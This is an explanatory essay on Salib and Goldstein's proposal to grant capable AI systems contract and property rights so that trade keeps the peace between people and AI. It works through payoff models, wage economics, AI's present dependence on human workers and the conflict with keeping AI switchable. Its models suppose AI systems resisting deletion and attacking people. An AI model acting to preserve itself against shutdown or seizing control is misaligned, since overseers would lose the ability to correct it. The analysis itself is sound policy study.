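*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving people and AI systems a reason to need each other. It considers future systems that have their own goals, plan strategically and are roughly as capable as people. The law now treats AI as property, so a company may delete a system whose goals are slightly wrong. A capable system would have reason to resist deletion, and people who expected this would have reason to act first.

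| Payoffs in the model | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A treaty would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

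Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI system might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while an attacker gains 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because they think these rights would make people less safe.

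The rights don't guarantee peace even in the model, since a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. The figure of 1,667 also assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, all future trades are worth a total of 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the sides trade once a day, peace can still be the better choice when gains lose almost a fifth of their value each year, but if they trade once a month, the limit is only about 0.7%.

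Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither study involved a group that could replace the other with machines.

### Having work without being able to live on it

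People can trade only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better with robots.

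Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot doing a technician's daily work would use 40 hours of chip time worth £2 an hour. The AI system would pay a technician up to £80 a day. If better software cut the chip time to four hours, the AI system would pay no more than £8. The technician may still have a comparative advantage, but few people could live on £8 a day.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a general version of this limit for an economy in which computers can do all work. A worker's wage settles at or below *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computing power needed to reproduce the work and *A* is the output added by each unit of computing power. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is gloomier, because land and energy are limited and AI systems could bid up their price. It offers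 a guess that the chance of wages falling below what people need to survive is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Even well-paid workers could lose most of their importance to the economy. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of national income cannot exceed their share of all computing power, counting brains as computers. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and that one brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. On those figures, eight billion people have at least 80,000 times the computing capacity of all computers, and computer capacity would need to double about 16 to 23 times to match theirs. If it kept growing after that, workers' share of income would fall towards zero.

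Low wages would not necessarily leave people poor. Epoch AI's author notes that they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity, and *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects people to control the wealth that AI creates. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about a reversal in which families living on government payments need the government more than it needs them.

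An AI system's reason to keep peace with people would weaken long before trading with them stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the system gains 3 from each trade with people, but could gain 2.9 by using robots instead. After attacking people, it would lose only 0.1 per trade, so peace would leave it better off only after 50,000 trades. If the robots were as good as people, peace would never leave it better off. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if AI needs nothing from people, or if AI is short of energy, since people need energy too.

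### What AI systems need from people today

A version of the restoration-time test can also measure AI systems' dependence on people. It estimates how long existing systems could keep running if people stopped supplying what they need. The times below are rough.

| Need | Who supplies it | How long AI could run without new supplies | Could automation replace these people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power station and grid workers | Hours to days, on batteries and generators | Mostly, though storm repairs would be hard |
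| Repairs | Technicians | Months, with fewer working machines each week | Yes, with good enough robots |
| Chips | A few factories and their many suppliers | Several years, until existing chips wear out | Slowly, because the supply chain is so long |
| New data | Patients, pupils, researchers | Indefinitely, but increasingly out of date | Partly, with sensors and automated laboratories |
| Legal permission | Parliaments, regulators, courts | No time if they enforce the law | No, but enforcement could lapse |

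Automation already does some of the work of keeping AI running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times because software handled the other interruptions, but technicians still had to replace the broken parts.

If everybody stopped work tomorrow, nearly all AI would stop within days. In that sense, AI depends completely on people, but mainly on electricians, technicians and chip engineers, many of them in a handful of countries. If Estonian teachers refused to work, ChatGPT would keep running. Grid workers could stop it, but they would also cut off power to hospitals.

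Schools and hospitals are more useful to AI systems as sources of data. If a new disease appeared, medical AI would have no records of it until someone examined the first patients. This gives doctors some influence over how the AI improves, but very little over whether it keeps working.

### Needs created by law or design

A government can also require institutions to use people. In Copenhagen, for example, a radiologist makes the final decision on every mammogram. This keeps radiologists employed and in practice, but it gives them less bargaining power than if they alone could read the images.

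A law that requires people to do a job can be suspended quickly if the job can be done without them. From 1951, Oregon required petrol station attendants to fill drivers' tanks, although drivers almost everywhere else learned to do it themselves. The law protected these jobs until the state dropped most of it in 2023. But Oregon had already suspended the rule in March 2020, when Covid left stations short of attendants, so that drivers could fill their own tanks. A health minister facing a radiologists' strike could just as quickly suspend a rule that radiologists must sign AI scan reports, but this would get the scans read only if the AI could work alone.

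The burden of rules like this also looks larger as AI improves. By a rough estimate, Copenhagen's radiologists spent between 64 and 191 hours reading low-risk mammograms for each cancer they found in them. Kulveit and colleagues expect requirements for human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, the more tempted they are to get around it. They still think such rules could allow time to develop better solutions.

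Engineers could make AI systems depend on people, for instance by using chips that stop working unless a person renews their licence. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest a more extreme version, a "dead hand" that would destroy resources AI systems value if the systems ever took over. Both would be harder to suspend than a law. Both could also fail by accident, and if the chips stopped working, a hospital that relied on them would lose its AI too.

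### Should people want mutual dependence?

Using trade to keep peace with AI systems conflicts with being able to stop them. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people don't attack AI systems because they would lose too much trade, so peace is most secure when people need AI badly. A school that cannot teach physics without AI would help to keep that peace. But to switch off an AI system that has gone wrong, people must be able to manage without it.

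For a tool, keeping control is a better aim than making it depend on people. Engineers make sure that they can turn off and replace a hospital's generator, and a ministry can treat today's AI the same way.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that the power to delete a capable AI system gives it a reason to fight. This objection is serious if people can no longer reliably control such systems, because trade might then be people's best remaining protection. But Salib and Goldstein think people can still control today's AI, and they expect rights for controllable systems to make little difference to safety. A government can therefore keep AI replaceable now without rejecting their proposal for later.

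In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) prioritise institutional reform and society's resilience. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, which would give ministries some time to prepare. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that America's critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks.

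Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The same criticism would apply to making radiologists read every low-risk mammogram just to preserve their bargaining power. Radiologists could instead spend some of those hours on difficult cases and on practice without AI, which would do more to preserve the service's ability to run without it.

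Patients would then need other ways to influence a hospital, since they could no longer count on doctors' power to refuse. A government could give them a right to a second opinion from a person, or let an independent inspector order a hospital to stop using an AI system. Neither would help much without doctors who can judge the AI's work.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people still have. A hospital could start by recording how often its doctors reject the AI's recommendations. If they almost never do, the AI may be very good or the doctors may have stopped checking. The hospital could find out which by occasionally giving them old scans with deliberately wrong AI reports.
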